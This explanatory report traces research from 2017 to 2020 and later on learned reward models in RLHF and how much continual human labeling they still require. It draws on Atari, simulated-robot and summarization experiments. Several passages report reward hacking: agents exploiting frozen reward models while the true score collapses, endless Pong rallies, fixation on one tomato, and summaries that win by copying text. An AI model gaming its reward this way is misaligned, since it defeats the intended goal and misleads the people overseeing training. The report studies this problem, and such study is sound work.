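# Whether learned reward models removed the need for continual human labeling

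## What a reward model does, and three questions about the labels it needs

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which of two outputs a person would prefer. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person judges one output better than another for the same input. The reward model then scores outputs in the person's place while a second model, the policy, is trained. The policy produces an output for each input, such as a robot's movement or a paragraph of text. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up to deep neural networks in 2017, and it later became a standard stage in building chatbots.

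People can't supply the scores directly because reinforcement learning uses so many of them. The policy tries something, receives a score, and shifts slightly toward whatever scored well. It often repeats this millions of times. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) judged direct human feedback impractical for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and wanted to reduce the feedback required by several orders of magnitude. With their method, a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

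Even with a saving on that scale, people may still have to keep labeling, because the policy keeps changing after they have compared its outputs. A reward model trained on the earlier outputs then has to score the new ones.

### The training loop

The loop begins when the policy produces two or more outputs for the same input and a person picks the best one. In the 2017 experiments, the outputs were video clips one or two seconds long. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, showed labelers pairs of summaries of the same Reddit post, some from the current policy and some from earlier models or human writers. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labelers four texts at a time to get more information from each reading of the prompt. They asked for choices instead of scores because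 people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained numbers.

Next, developers fit the reward model to those choices. Write r(A) for the score that the reward model gives output A. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 1 point more than B, the formula predicts that a person will choose A about 73% of the time. A lead of 2 points gives about 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0. Chess ratings work the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how often one beats the other.

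Fitting means adjusting the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training program computes a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. If the model scored A 1 point above B and the person chose A, the loss is 0.31. The loss rises to 1.31 if the person chose B, and the program then changes the network more strongly, to bring the two scores together or reverse them. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that a labeler responds at random 10% of the time, so no choice can have a predicted probability above 95%, however large the gap in scores.

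Then the policy trains against the fitted model. It produces an output, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. No person takes part in this step. Ziegler and colleagues ran 2 million trials for each policy but used at most tens of thousands of human labels. The reward model can score outputs that nobody has compared because it generalizes from similar outputs that people have compared. This generalization accounts for all the savings in human labeling, but it also causes the method's problems.

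### The KL penalty

Developers usually don't train the policy on the raw score. They subtract a penalty that grows as the policy departs from its starting point. In the form that Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both used, the reward for output y to input x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the current policy gives the output, ρ(y|x) is the probability the starting policy gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. If the policy has become 20 times as likely to write an output, the logarithm is about 3, and with β at 0.1 the output loses 0.3 points. An output that is as likely as before loses nothing. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the KL divergence between the two policies, which measures how far training has moved the probabilities, in nats (units of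 the natural logarithm).

The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's text close to the kind the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. In Ziegler and colleagues' tasks where labelers judged only the style of a continuation, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic.

Keeping the policy close to its starting point matters most for the question of labels, because old comparisons then stay useful for longer. A developer who doesn't want to buy new comparisons can raise β instead, but the policy will improve less. In a test where they knew the true reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found that a policy allowed to move further from its starting point earned higher reward, though its text became less natural.

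### How a good reward model goes wrong

Suppose a model answers questions about houseplants, and its first answers contain one, two or three tips. In 1,000 comparisons, people mostly prefer the answer with more tips because the extra ones are useful, and the reward model fits these choices well by adding a point per tip. Training then pushes the policy toward longer lists. People would prefer longer lists only up to five tips, because any further tips are filler, but the reward model has no data on lists that long. It gives a twelve-tip answer 12 points and a three-tip answer 3. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it predicts that a person will choose the twelve-tip answer more than 99.9% of the time, although most people would choose the three-tip answer.

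Distribution shift is the difference between the outputs a reward model learned from and those it later has to score. In the example, it begins with the fourth tip. Over-optimization, which means training past the point where a higher reward-model score goes with worse outputs by the true standard, begins only with the sixth. At four and five tips, the reward model is already extrapolating, but its scores still rank the outputs correctly. So distribution shift doesn't always do damage, and a developer can't tell from the score alone when it starts to, because the score rises throughout.

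New comparisons would fix this fault. People compare five-tip answers with twelve-tip answers, the developer refits the reward model, and its score stops rising after five tips. The policy then moves toward whatever the new reward model wrongly rewards, perhaps the use of Latin names. The KL penalty helps without new labels, but it can discourage useful changes as well as harmful ones. If the policy has become a million times as likely to write a certain twelve-tip answer, the deduction is 13.8 times β. With β at 0.1, the deduction is 1.4 points, far too little to cancel a lead of 9. With β at 1, it is more than enough, but the penalty may then also outweigh the reward for adding the useful fourth and fifth tips.

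In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 DeepMind research agenda, Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out that a reward model has to be accurate about outputs the policy has never produced. Otherwise it can't steer the policy toward new good behavior, or away from bad behavior before it occurs. They knew of no principled way to solve this problem.

### Offline, batched and continuous collection

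In offline collection, a developer gathers all comparisons once, before training the policy. This is the simplest arrangement, and the only one in which labeling ends before that training begins.

In batched collection, developers collect comparisons, train the reward model and train the policy against it, then repeat the cycle with comparisons of the new policy's outputs. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) describes a recent version, in which the policy trains against a learned reward until over-optimization sets in, or for a fixed number of steps. The developers then gather new expert feedback and update the reward model. Within each round, the policy's outputs still drift away from those that were labeled, but the developers limit the drift by choosing when to stop.

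Collecting labels continuously removes most of that gap. People compare outputs and the reward model is retrained while the policy is still learning. Ziegler and colleagues set a schedule for the labels, paused training whenever the labelers fell behind, and retrained the reward model 19 times after the first fit. A practical weakness is that this kind of training works worse when labels arrive late, as the forum post *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* observes.

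Labeling can continue throughout training at a falling rate. Christiano and colleagues reduced the labeling rate in inverse proportion to the time elapsed, so after twice as many steps people answered about half as many queries per unit of time. Under that rule, each doubling of the training run requires roughly as many labels as the doubling before it, so labeling never finishes but becomes a smaller and smaller part of the work.

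The papers use these words loosely. Stiennon and colleagues used "offline" for a procedure that alternated large batches with retraining, which is batched collection as defined above. "Online" can mean either batched or continuous collection.

### What the early proposals promised

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, had argued for learned rewards in a series of blog posts on AI control, which the website Arbital reproduced. *Reward engineering*, as it appears on Arbital, proposes training a learner to predict human judgments and using the predictions where real feedback would cost too much.

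The longer argument, in Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, starts from a contrast with image classification, where people label a set of pictures once and researchers train any number of models on it. Judgments of a system's own answers can't be reused this way, because answers differ between systems and change as a system learns. Christiano expected that developers might need new data several times while training a single model. His remedy was an evaluator that learns to predict people's ratings while it trains the system. He left open whether the evaluator should give absolute scores or compare several answers, but saw one advantage in comparisons. The standard may have to rise as the system improves, and an absolute scale would then need constant readjustment.

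Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a person on a tiny random fraction of decisions, say one in 100,000, and predicts what the person would have said about the rest. Christiano argued against reducing that fraction to zero, because a person who is never consulted forgets how to do the job and the predictor needs examples. He thought meeting both needs might take little human work, since one person could serve thousands of machines and a sophisticated predictor could learn a great deal from other sources. He allowed that a good enough predictor might not need anyone available at all, but to be cautious he assumed that it would. This is the closest the early posts come to eliminating human labels, and it depends on a predictor much better than any that existed then.

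A companion piece, Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, explains why the few labels should be spread over time. Training data collected beforehand goes out of date as conditions change, so it may not match the cases the system later handles. If people instead label a small random sample of those cases, and the system can't tell in advance which ones, the labeled cases can't differ systematically from the rest.

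The 2017 paper took the same position. Its stated aim was to produce behavior that people prefer, using as few queries as possible. DeepMind (2017) presented the method as needing little feedback and listed further reductions as future work. The researchers also tried gathering all comparisons at the start of training, got poor results, and concluded that "human feedback needs to be intertwined with RL learning rather than provided statically." They thought they had brought the cost under control, at least for games. By their estimate, 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

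Leike and colleagues turned this into a general program the next year. They wanted the training of well-behaved agents to be "economical", meaning no worse in cost or performance than other ways of training agents, so that nobody would have a reason to skip it. One advantage they listed was that the user need not give feedback on every interaction. But they also put the amount of feedback first on their list of unsolved challenges, and left open whether a realistic budget would cover enough of it to train an accurate reward model. In their design, the reward model and the agent learn at the same time, with the user in the loop. They warned that when developers freeze the reward model, the agent learns to exploit its loopholes and nobody corrects them. They also noted that timely feedback could become too expensive unless the agent helped decide when to ask for it.

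These papers promised, or in the case of the 2018 agenda hoped for, far fewer labels per hour of training, but none promised one-time labeling. They expected some of the labels to arrive during training. The expense has grown since the $36 estimate. The 2026 version of Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of using human data well at hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. It names two main challenges, which are the cost and complexity of collection and the need for comparisons on outputs of the model in training. Lambert calls the second need "not well documented" and bases the case for it largely on technical reports that describe several rounds of training.

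### Three questions

Whether reward models removed the need for continual human labeling depends on which need is meant.

Do reward models reduce the number of labels needed per unit of training? Answering this requires comparing how many labels a policy needs to reach a given quality with and without a reward model. The number without one is hard to measure because no group of people can score every trial. Ye and Benton measured it by using a strong language model in place of the human expert. Training directly on that model's scores took on the order of 100,000 samples. With a learned reward, a small model that wrote short stories made the same gain with a third of the samples, and a larger one that wrote research plans did so with a tenth. Ye and Benton collected new feedback at intervals throughout training, so the saving did not come from ending feedback collection early.

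Does one batch of comparisons last for all of training? The cleanest test is to train two policies with the same number of comparisons, supplying them all at the start for one and during training for the other, and then have people judge the results. If the second policy had more comparisons, it might win for that reason alone. Company practice is weaker evidence, because a developer who collects more comparisons may want new topics or more careful labelers, and one who uses a single batch may have trained only lightly. The answer can also change with the length of the run, so it helps to know how far the policy moved from its starting point, in nats of KL divergence.

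Must the later labels come from people? An AI label is a comparison made by a language model instead of a person. Researchers could test whether AI labels are an adequate substitute by having people and a model label the same late outputs, training a policy on each set of labels, and asking other people to judge the two policies. Agreement on early outputs is poor evidence because the AI labeler is also learned and, like a reward model, can fail on unfamiliar material. It also matters how much human judgment already went into the labeler through earlier comparisons or written rules. Leike and colleagues proposed a partial substitute, recursive reward modeling, in which agents that people have already trained help them evaluate the next agent. People do a smaller share of the work at each level, but Leike and colleagues could not say whether mistakes at one level would grow at the next. According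 to Lambert, the balance of human and AI comparisons used to train the latest models is not publicly known.

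## Simulated robots and Atari games, 2017 to 2018

The 2017 experiments took place in physics simulators and video games, which already contain a reward function, such as distance covered or points scored. Christiano and colleagues hid that function from the agent and trained it on people's comparisons of its behavior instead. They could then check the agent's performance against the hidden reward. Chatbots have no built-in reward function to check against, so these experiments give unusually clear evidence about how reliable a learned reward is.

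### How the 2017 system collected labels

People took 3 to 5 seconds on average to compare a pair of clips. Labeling, training the agent and refitting the reward model all ran at the same time, and none had to wait for the others. The reward therefore kept changing as the agent learned, so the researchers favored reinforcement learning algorithms that could handle this.

The reward model was an ensemble of three neural networks, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons. The agent's reward was the average of their normalized scores. The system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and showed people the ones on which the networks' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues called this method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

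People labeled a large batch of comparisons at the start, then labeled at a falling rate. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons were of an untrained agent's behavior, as were the first 500 for each Atari game. After that, the Atari labeling rate was roughly proportional to 5 million / (T + 5 million), where T is the number of frames played so far. The rate fell to about half by 5 million frames and about a tenth by 45 million. This schedule was meant to produce a decent reward model early while still allowing corrections when the agent reached new situations.

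For Atari, the researchers also discarded old labels. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 so that comparisons of the agent's newest behavior would carry enough weight. A full run used 5,500 labels, so nearly half had been discarded by the end. Christiano and colleagues were already treating comparisons as something that goes out of date before they tested whether one batch would stay useful.

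### Results against the true reward

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Some runs used human labels, and others used synthetic labels from a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward was also high for behavior that usually leads to success. Human labels were typically 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones. They worked better than synthetic labels on a task called Ant, where the instructions told people to prefer a robot standing upright, which turned out to be a useful hint.

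The Atari games were harder, and results varied widely across the seven tested, even though people supplied 5,500 comparisons for each. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or approach training on the true score. With synthetic labels, agents in Seaquest and Q*bert took longer to get near that level, and agents in Space Invaders and Breakout never reached it. With human labels, the Q*bert agent couldn't clear the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human labels beat the one trained on the score. An agent exploring at random rarely passes another car, but people rewarded any progress toward passing one.

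The method was meant for tasks with no reward function, such as the backflip. OpenAI researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip than the comparisons had. A simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and an Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them from about 1,300.

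### How large the savings were

Christiano and colleagues reported that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and estimated that this reduced the feedback needed by roughly three orders of magnitude. In the Atari experiments, people made 5,500 comparisons, each between two clips of 25 steps. That is 275,000 steps out of 50 million, or about 0.55%, a reduction of about 180 times. Counting judgments instead of steps gives a reduction of about 9,000 times. The estimate of three orders of magnitude lies between these two figures.

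These figures measure the small share of the training that people looked at. They don't compare the method with a working alternative, since nobody trained an agent by having a person score every step. A fairer baseline would be an agent that receives the true reward on only 1% of its steps. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, said that such an agent would perform very poorly, but they reported no results for it. The method surely reduces human labeling by a large amount, though the exact amount depends on what one counts.

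Labor for an Atari run cost about as much as computing ($36 against $25), so Christiano and colleagues thought that cutting labels further would bring diminishing returns. But three of the DeepMind researchers on the project, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), wrote in *Learning through human feedback* that several hundred to several thousand comparisons per task was still too many for real-world problems. Few real tasks can be judged in seconds, as a Pong clip can.

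### Gathering every label at the start

Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, which remove or change one component at a time, to find out which parts of their system mattered. In one, they gathered every comparison at the start, which gave the poor results already mentioned. The robot tasks used 700 labels and five runs per condition. The Atari games used three runs, with 5,000 labels for the upfront condition and 5,500 for the other conditions. All the labels were synthetic.

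In some Pong runs, the agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball in play in very long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

Christiano and colleagues blamed distribution shift. The agent meets new situations as it learns, so a reward model fitted to the early ones captures only part of the true reward, and the agent then maximizes that part. An untrained Pong player misses nearly every ball and almost never scores, so the reward model may have learned to penalize misses and little else.

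The labels were synthetic, so human error can't have caused the failure. The gap of 500 labels in the Atari runs is also too small to be a likely cause. But this was a harsh test of one-time labeling, because all the upfront comparisons showed an agent that had learned nothing. The reward model had therefore not been trained on any competent play. A developer who starts with a fairly good policy would need much less from the first batch of labels.

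The researchers concluded that feedback in general has to be interleaved with training, which goes further than a few runs on simple tasks can support. The version published at the NeurIPS conference describes the result itself more carefully, saying that offline training "can lead to bizarre behavior", but draws the same general conclusion.

If labels have to arrive during training, their timing may not matter much. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared three labeling schedules in *B-Pref*, a set of benchmark tasks for this kind of learning. All three used the same total number of synthetic labels, but one spread them evenly, one put more at the beginning, and one put more toward the end. The differences were small in most of the simulated robot tasks, though none of the schedules put all the labels at the start.

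### Freezing a finished reward model

The 2018 Atari paper examined a question more relevant to developers, which was whether a new agent could train without further labels against the reward model from a successful run. Labeling had continued throughout that run, so the reward model had seen both clumsy and skilled play.

Ibarz and colleagues used six games from the earlier work (Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert and Seaquest) and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. Each agent began by imitating recordings of an expert player and then improved through comparisons. With about 1,000 comparisons, agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. The recordings typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

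The full schedule had 6,800 labels, with 500 at the start and 6,300 spread over 50 million steps at a falling rate. Under the formula for that rate, about a quarter of the 6,300 arrived in the second half of training. The reward model was retrained every 100,000 steps, or 500 times in a run, and stayed fixed in between. The human labelers worked in sessions about six hours apart, so their answers reached the reward model at about every twelfth retraining.

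For the reuse test, the researchers took the reward model from the best full-schedule run for each game, froze it, and trained a new agent from scratch for another 50 million steps. This setup favored the new agent, because its reward model was fully trained from the first step and came from the best run. Yet the new agent did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than agents trained alongside a changing reward model.

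The new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where it found behavior that earned a high score from the reward model but not from the game. In the plotted runs, one per game, the predicted reward kept climbing while the actual score collapsed. Ibarz and colleagues reported no such collapse in the other six games, so a frozen reward model did not always fail.

They traced part of the problem to timing. The learned reward tracked the true score fairly well over 1,000 steps but less well over 25, and an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong moment. For instance, if a reward model gives credit for being close to a treasure, an agent can collect that credit repeatedly without ever picking the treasure up. Rewards are also rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, so in most pairs neither clip contains any points, and each label carries less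 information.

The original agents had trained against earlier versions of the same reward models without lasting harm. Ibarz and colleagues attributed this to continued labeling. Once an exploit became common in the agent's play, clips showing it were compared with other clips and lost, so the exploit soon stopped earning reward. In some runs, they saw the score fall temporarily while the predicted reward rose, then recover. Reward hacking (earning reward through loopholes instead of the intended behavior) persisted only when labeling had stopped.

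Leike and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the Atari paper, called exploitation of this kind possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. But they counted the Atari results among the few signs that such exploitation can be avoided in practice.

The comparisons collected during training also have to be good. Most of the experiments used synthetic labels, and human labels gave clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, labelers marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no such penalty, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. Labelers kept providing such comparisons throughout training, and more of them would only have reinforced the wrong goal.

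### Later tests of reuse

The frozen-model test took up half a page, and few researchers followed it up. The closest successor is *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023). They trained a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah on synthetic comparisons, froze the reward model, and used it to train new agents. They kept the number of comparisons the same but varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of labeling. Longer training between rounds improved the first agent's performance but made the new agents perform worse.

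The likely reason is that, with long training between rounds, most of the clips being compared showed the robot already running well, and few showed how a bad runner becomes a good one. A reward model fitted to those clips can fine-tune a skilled agent but gives a beginner poor guidance. McKinney and colleagues argued that a reward model which works only for the agent it was trained alongside hasn't really captured the goal. In a toy world of two rooms, averaging five reward models instead of using one removed the failures. The team was unsure whether the Atari failures had the same cause.

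*Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports more encouraging results. It gave the reward model extra training, which required no labels, on how the simulated world changes from one moment to the next, then froze the model and used it to train new agents. On a four-legged walking task with more than 200 comparisons, the new agents beat those trained alongside the reward model and learned faster than agents given the true reward. On a two-legged walking task, they usually did slightly worse. Reuse can therefore work, at least when the task is simple and the reward model has also learned how the simulated world behaves.

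There is also evidence that new labels don't always repair a faulty reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) collected new comparisons in repeated rounds, using small environments where rewards are easy to exploit. Performance fell after some rounds and rose after others. In one environment, the agent should water every tomato, and earns reward only the first time it reaches each one. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had been trained on many pairs in which the clip with more visits to tomatoes won. These labels were correct, but they fit both the intended rule and one that rewards every visit. The model learned the second rule, and the agent settled on a single tomato.

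Reuse across different tasks is even rarer. According to *PrefO2O* (2026), standard methods typically learn a new reward model from scratch for each task, and an earlier attempt to reuse one still needed hundreds to thousands of new comparisons per task.

The large reductions in labeling in 2017 and 2018 thus came from runs in which labels kept arriving until the end, at a falling rate. Stopping early would have saved few additional labels, since they were already sparse by then, and in three of the nine Atari games a new agent trained without further labels failed badly. Ibarz and colleagues noticed these failures because Atari games have scores. On a task without a score, a developer who stopped labeling would still need people to check the result.

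## Summarization at OpenAI, 2019 to 2020

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to written text, which has no score to check against. They used a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and gave it four tasks. In two tasks, the policy continued a book excerpt, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the other two, it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail or posts from Reddit. Researchers call the collection of Reddit posts TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") because posters put those letters before their own summaries.

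On every task, the team compared offline with continuous collection at equal numbers of human labels.

### The 2019 label schedule

Continuous collection began with people choosing the best of four texts written by GPT-2 before any preference training. The system fitted a first reward model to these choices and began training the policy. It then kept sending labelers texts from the current policy, with at least 1,000 questions awaiting answers at any time. Answers typically came back in about 30 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019).

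A formula set how many labels had to be in before each training episode, in which the policy writes one text and receives one score:

l(n) = N0 + (N − N0)(1 − (1 − n/Nep)²)

Here l(n) is the number of labels required before episode n, N0 is the number collected before training, N is the total number of labels, and Nep is the total number of episodes, which was 2 million. Halfway through training, n/Nep is 0.5 and the last factor is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75, so three quarters of the labels to be collected during training have been collected. A run that starts with 10,000 of its 60,000 labels needs 47,500 by the halfway point and 59,500 when 90% of training is over. The labeling rate falls linearly to zero at the end of training.

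The system retrained the reward model 19 times, at equal intervals in the number of labels collected. Labels arrived faster early on, so about half of the retrainings fell in the first 30% of training and only about five in the second half. Each retraining started from the original GPT-2 and made one pass through every label collected so far. The 2017 Atari system had kept only the latest 3,000 labels.

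Some of the questions checked progress by showing two texts from the original GPT-2 next to two from the current policy. The answers showed how often labelers preferred the policy's texts. The system also added these answers to the reward model's training data, so the reward model regularly learned from comparisons of old and new outputs.

If N0 equals N, the second term of the formula disappears and collection is offline, so all the labels are for texts generated by the original GPT-2.

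### Style needed one batch, summaries perhaps more

One batch of labels was enough for the style tasks. With 5,000 labels each, the offline and continuous policies split the votes 50-50 on happy text and 48-52 on descriptive text. For each result, three labelers voted on each of 1,024 book excerpts. The offline policies also beat the original GPT-2 88% of the time on happy text and 86% on descriptive text.

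Two policies with 5,000 and 20,000 offline labels were also almost even, at 48-52 and 47-53. Quadrupling the labels made so little difference that their timing could hardly have mattered much. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that style needs little data because a language model already learns a good deal about sentiment from ordinary text. They also kept these policies close to the starting model, at 10 nats for happy text and 6 for descriptive text. One batch of labels was therefore enough when the judgment was easy and the policy moved only a short distance from that model.

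The same project measured how many labels a reward model saves, using a sentiment classifier in place of people. A policy trained directly on the classifier's scores needed a score for every text it wrote. A policy trained on a reward model did nearly as well after the classifier had made only 20,000 to 60,000 choices. With 2 million episodes in a run, that is 33 to 100 times fewer judgments. This comparison is fairer than any available for Atari because one of the two policies received feedback on every text. With human labels, there were 400 episodes per judgment for the style tasks and 33 for summaries, compared with 9,000 in the Atari runs.

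The timing of label collection seemed to matter for summaries. With 60,000 labels each, the policy trained with continuous collection beat the offline policy on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the paper's table of results. The introduction gives 71% for Reddit and doesn't explain the difference. It may have used the wrong number, since the paper also reports that the winning policy copied whole sentences from Reddit posts 71% of the time. The table is the safer source because it lists both sides of every comparison.

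On news articles, the continuous policy's average score was about 3 points higher on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. The team thought that gap might be largely noise, warning that training runs vary considerably and are expensive to repeat with human labelers. On Reddit posts, the two policies' ROUGE scores were almost the same, at 11.2 and 11.1. The warning also applies to the 65%, which compares the same two policies.

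Another row of the table suggests how large the noise can be. On Reddit posts, a policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 30,000 only 40% of the time. Doubling the labels shouldn't make a policy worse, so luck in training can apparently shift a result by ten points or more. The win rates of 64% and 65% both favor continuous collection, at 14 and 15 points above an even split. Continuous collection probably has a real advantage, but its size is unknown.

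In practice, developers could also check labels more carefully for an offline policy, because they gather every label before training and don't need answers within half an hour. But Ziegler and colleagues had expected continuous collection to be crucial, so they required the same fast turnaround from labelers in the offline runs.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019), from the same month, used a reward model fitted to a single batch of 2,500 news summaries that crowd workers had already rated for other researchers. The summaries came from human writers and four older summarization systems, not from the policies later trained with the reward model. Those policies were trained without any new labels, and people rated their summaries above those of policies trained on ROUGE.

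ROUGE was fairly easy to beat. Böhm and colleagues found that more than half of the summaries ROUGE rated as good were not good by people's ratings. Some of their policies were also limited to selecting sentences from the article, which left little room for the kind of strange output that a reward model wrongly scores highly.

### How labelers came to reward copying

The winning summarization policies in the 2019 experiments mostly copied from their source texts. About 71% of the sentences in their Reddit summaries and 98% of those in their news summaries were verbatim. The copying was somewhat selective. The Reddit policy copied a post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with "hi", "so" or a similar filler.

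The researchers told labelers to mark down summaries that included information missing from the text, but did not mention copying. The original GPT-2 sometimes copied from the text, and its copied summaries tended to be true. Labelers chose them for that reason, so the reward model learned to score copying highly and the policy copied more. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset. The copying policies produced 26 accurate Reddit summaries and 29 accurate news summaries, while the original GPT-2 produced 6 of each. Rewarding copying was therefore reasonable if accuracy was the main concern.

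Accuracy can't explain all of the labelers' choices, though. They preferred the policy's Reddit summaries to the posters' own 96% of the time, and preferred the first three sentences of a post to the policy's summaries 55% of the time. The researchers read the human-written summaries and found them accurate and better at conveying the overall message. According to OpenAI, labelers wanted to work as quickly as possible, and looking for copied sentences is much faster than judging a summary.

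The need for fast answers made poor labeling hard to catch. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had already agreed. These all used texts by the original GPT-2, so at first a labeler couldn't tell them from real questions. As the policy changed, its texts began to look different from those in the test questions, and a labeler could in principle recognize the tests. Distribution shift therefore weakened both the reward model and the checks on the labelers. When the system identified a poor labeler, some of that person's answers might already have been used in training.

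The labels from this process were noisy. For Reddit posts, an author of the paper and a labeler chose the same summary out of four 38% of the time, according to the appendix. Two authors did so 61% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. The main text gives 46% for an author and a labeler, but the appendix gives that figure for two labelers.

Continuous labeling did not correct the copying, because labelers rewarded it in every round, much as labelers had kept rewarding the wrong behavior in Pong.

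In an earlier version of the project, labelers rated texts from 1 to 10 instead of choosing between them, and their standards drifted during training as they got used to the changing policy's output. Christiano had given this risk as a reason to prefer comparisons. The drift also makes old and new ratings hard to combine in one training set.

### Why OpenAI switched to batches

Ziegler and colleagues still thought that continuous label collection had been necessary for the best summaries, but they gave it up for practical reasons. Gathering labels, fitting the reward model and training the policy all ran as parts of one program, and a fault in any of them ruined the whole run. To find and fix a fault, they often had to switch temporarily to offline collection.

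One bug reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write whatever labelers liked least. The instructions told labelers to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and the policy was soon writing nothing else. The bug also reversed the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Labelers were involved throughout training but had no way to stop it, and the researchers thought that giving them one would have prevented the problem.

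The team recommended batched collection for future work because labelers could take days instead of minutes and researchers could work on one component at a time. Human labels are expensive, so there would never be enough of them to make refitting the reward model from scratch a burden. The team also cited a dialogue project by Jiwei Li and colleagues (2016), which had found in simulation that batched and continuous training performed similarly.

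Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2019 project, followed this plan for Reddit summaries and retrained the reward model each time on all the data collected so far. They used models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, and started the policy from a model trained to imitate the posters' own summaries. By the end, they had collected 64,832 comparisons.

OpenAI's researchers also changed how labelers worked. According to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, they hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which gave the contractors less reason to rush. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed summaries that made sense only to someone who knew the post. Researchers answered questions in a chat room, held video calls about disagreements, and dismissed the weakest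 labelers.

Agreement between labelers and researchers was much better than in 2019. On pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter starting model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than researchers agreed with each other (73%). Guessing would give 50%, since people chose between two summaries instead of four as in 2019. Over the whole training set, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers about 73% of the time.

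The copying problem went away. About 46% of the word pairs in the larger policy's summaries matched the post, slightly less than the 49% for the model it started from. Labelers preferred its summaries to the posters' own about 70% of the time, or 65% after a correction for length. These results can't be attributed to the batches alone, because the labelers' pay and training, the size of the models and the starting policy had also changed. Even in 2019, policies that started from an imitation model had copied only 6% of their sentences on Reddit posts and 30% on news, though labelers at the time preferred the policies that copied more.

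### Four reward models in one project

Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of reward models as the labels came in, and an appendix to their paper lists which summaries people had compared for each. Some of those summaries came from best-of-N, a simple substitute for reinforcement learning that draws N summaries from a model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the resulting outputs from the starting model is ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is 1.2 nats for N = 8 and 3.2 for N = 63.

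| Reward model | Comparisons in total | Main additions | Farthest outputs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,790 | Human-written summaries and a first imitation model | 0 nats |
| Second | 41,914 | Larger imitation models and best-of-8 picks | 1.2 nats |
| Third | 47,145 | Best-of-63 picks and the first policy trained by reinforcement learning | 3.2 nats |
| Fourth | 64,709 | Three policies trained against the third reward model, and best-of-N picks up to N = 512 | 19 nats |

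The totals are sums of the counts in the appendix, which come to slightly less than the published 64,832.

Most of the labels for the first three reward models compared imitation models' summaries with human-written ones or with each other. Only about a fifth of the third model's comparisons included a summary that a reward model had helped produce, and none of those summaries came from a policy with a KL divergence of more than 3.2 nats from the imitation model.

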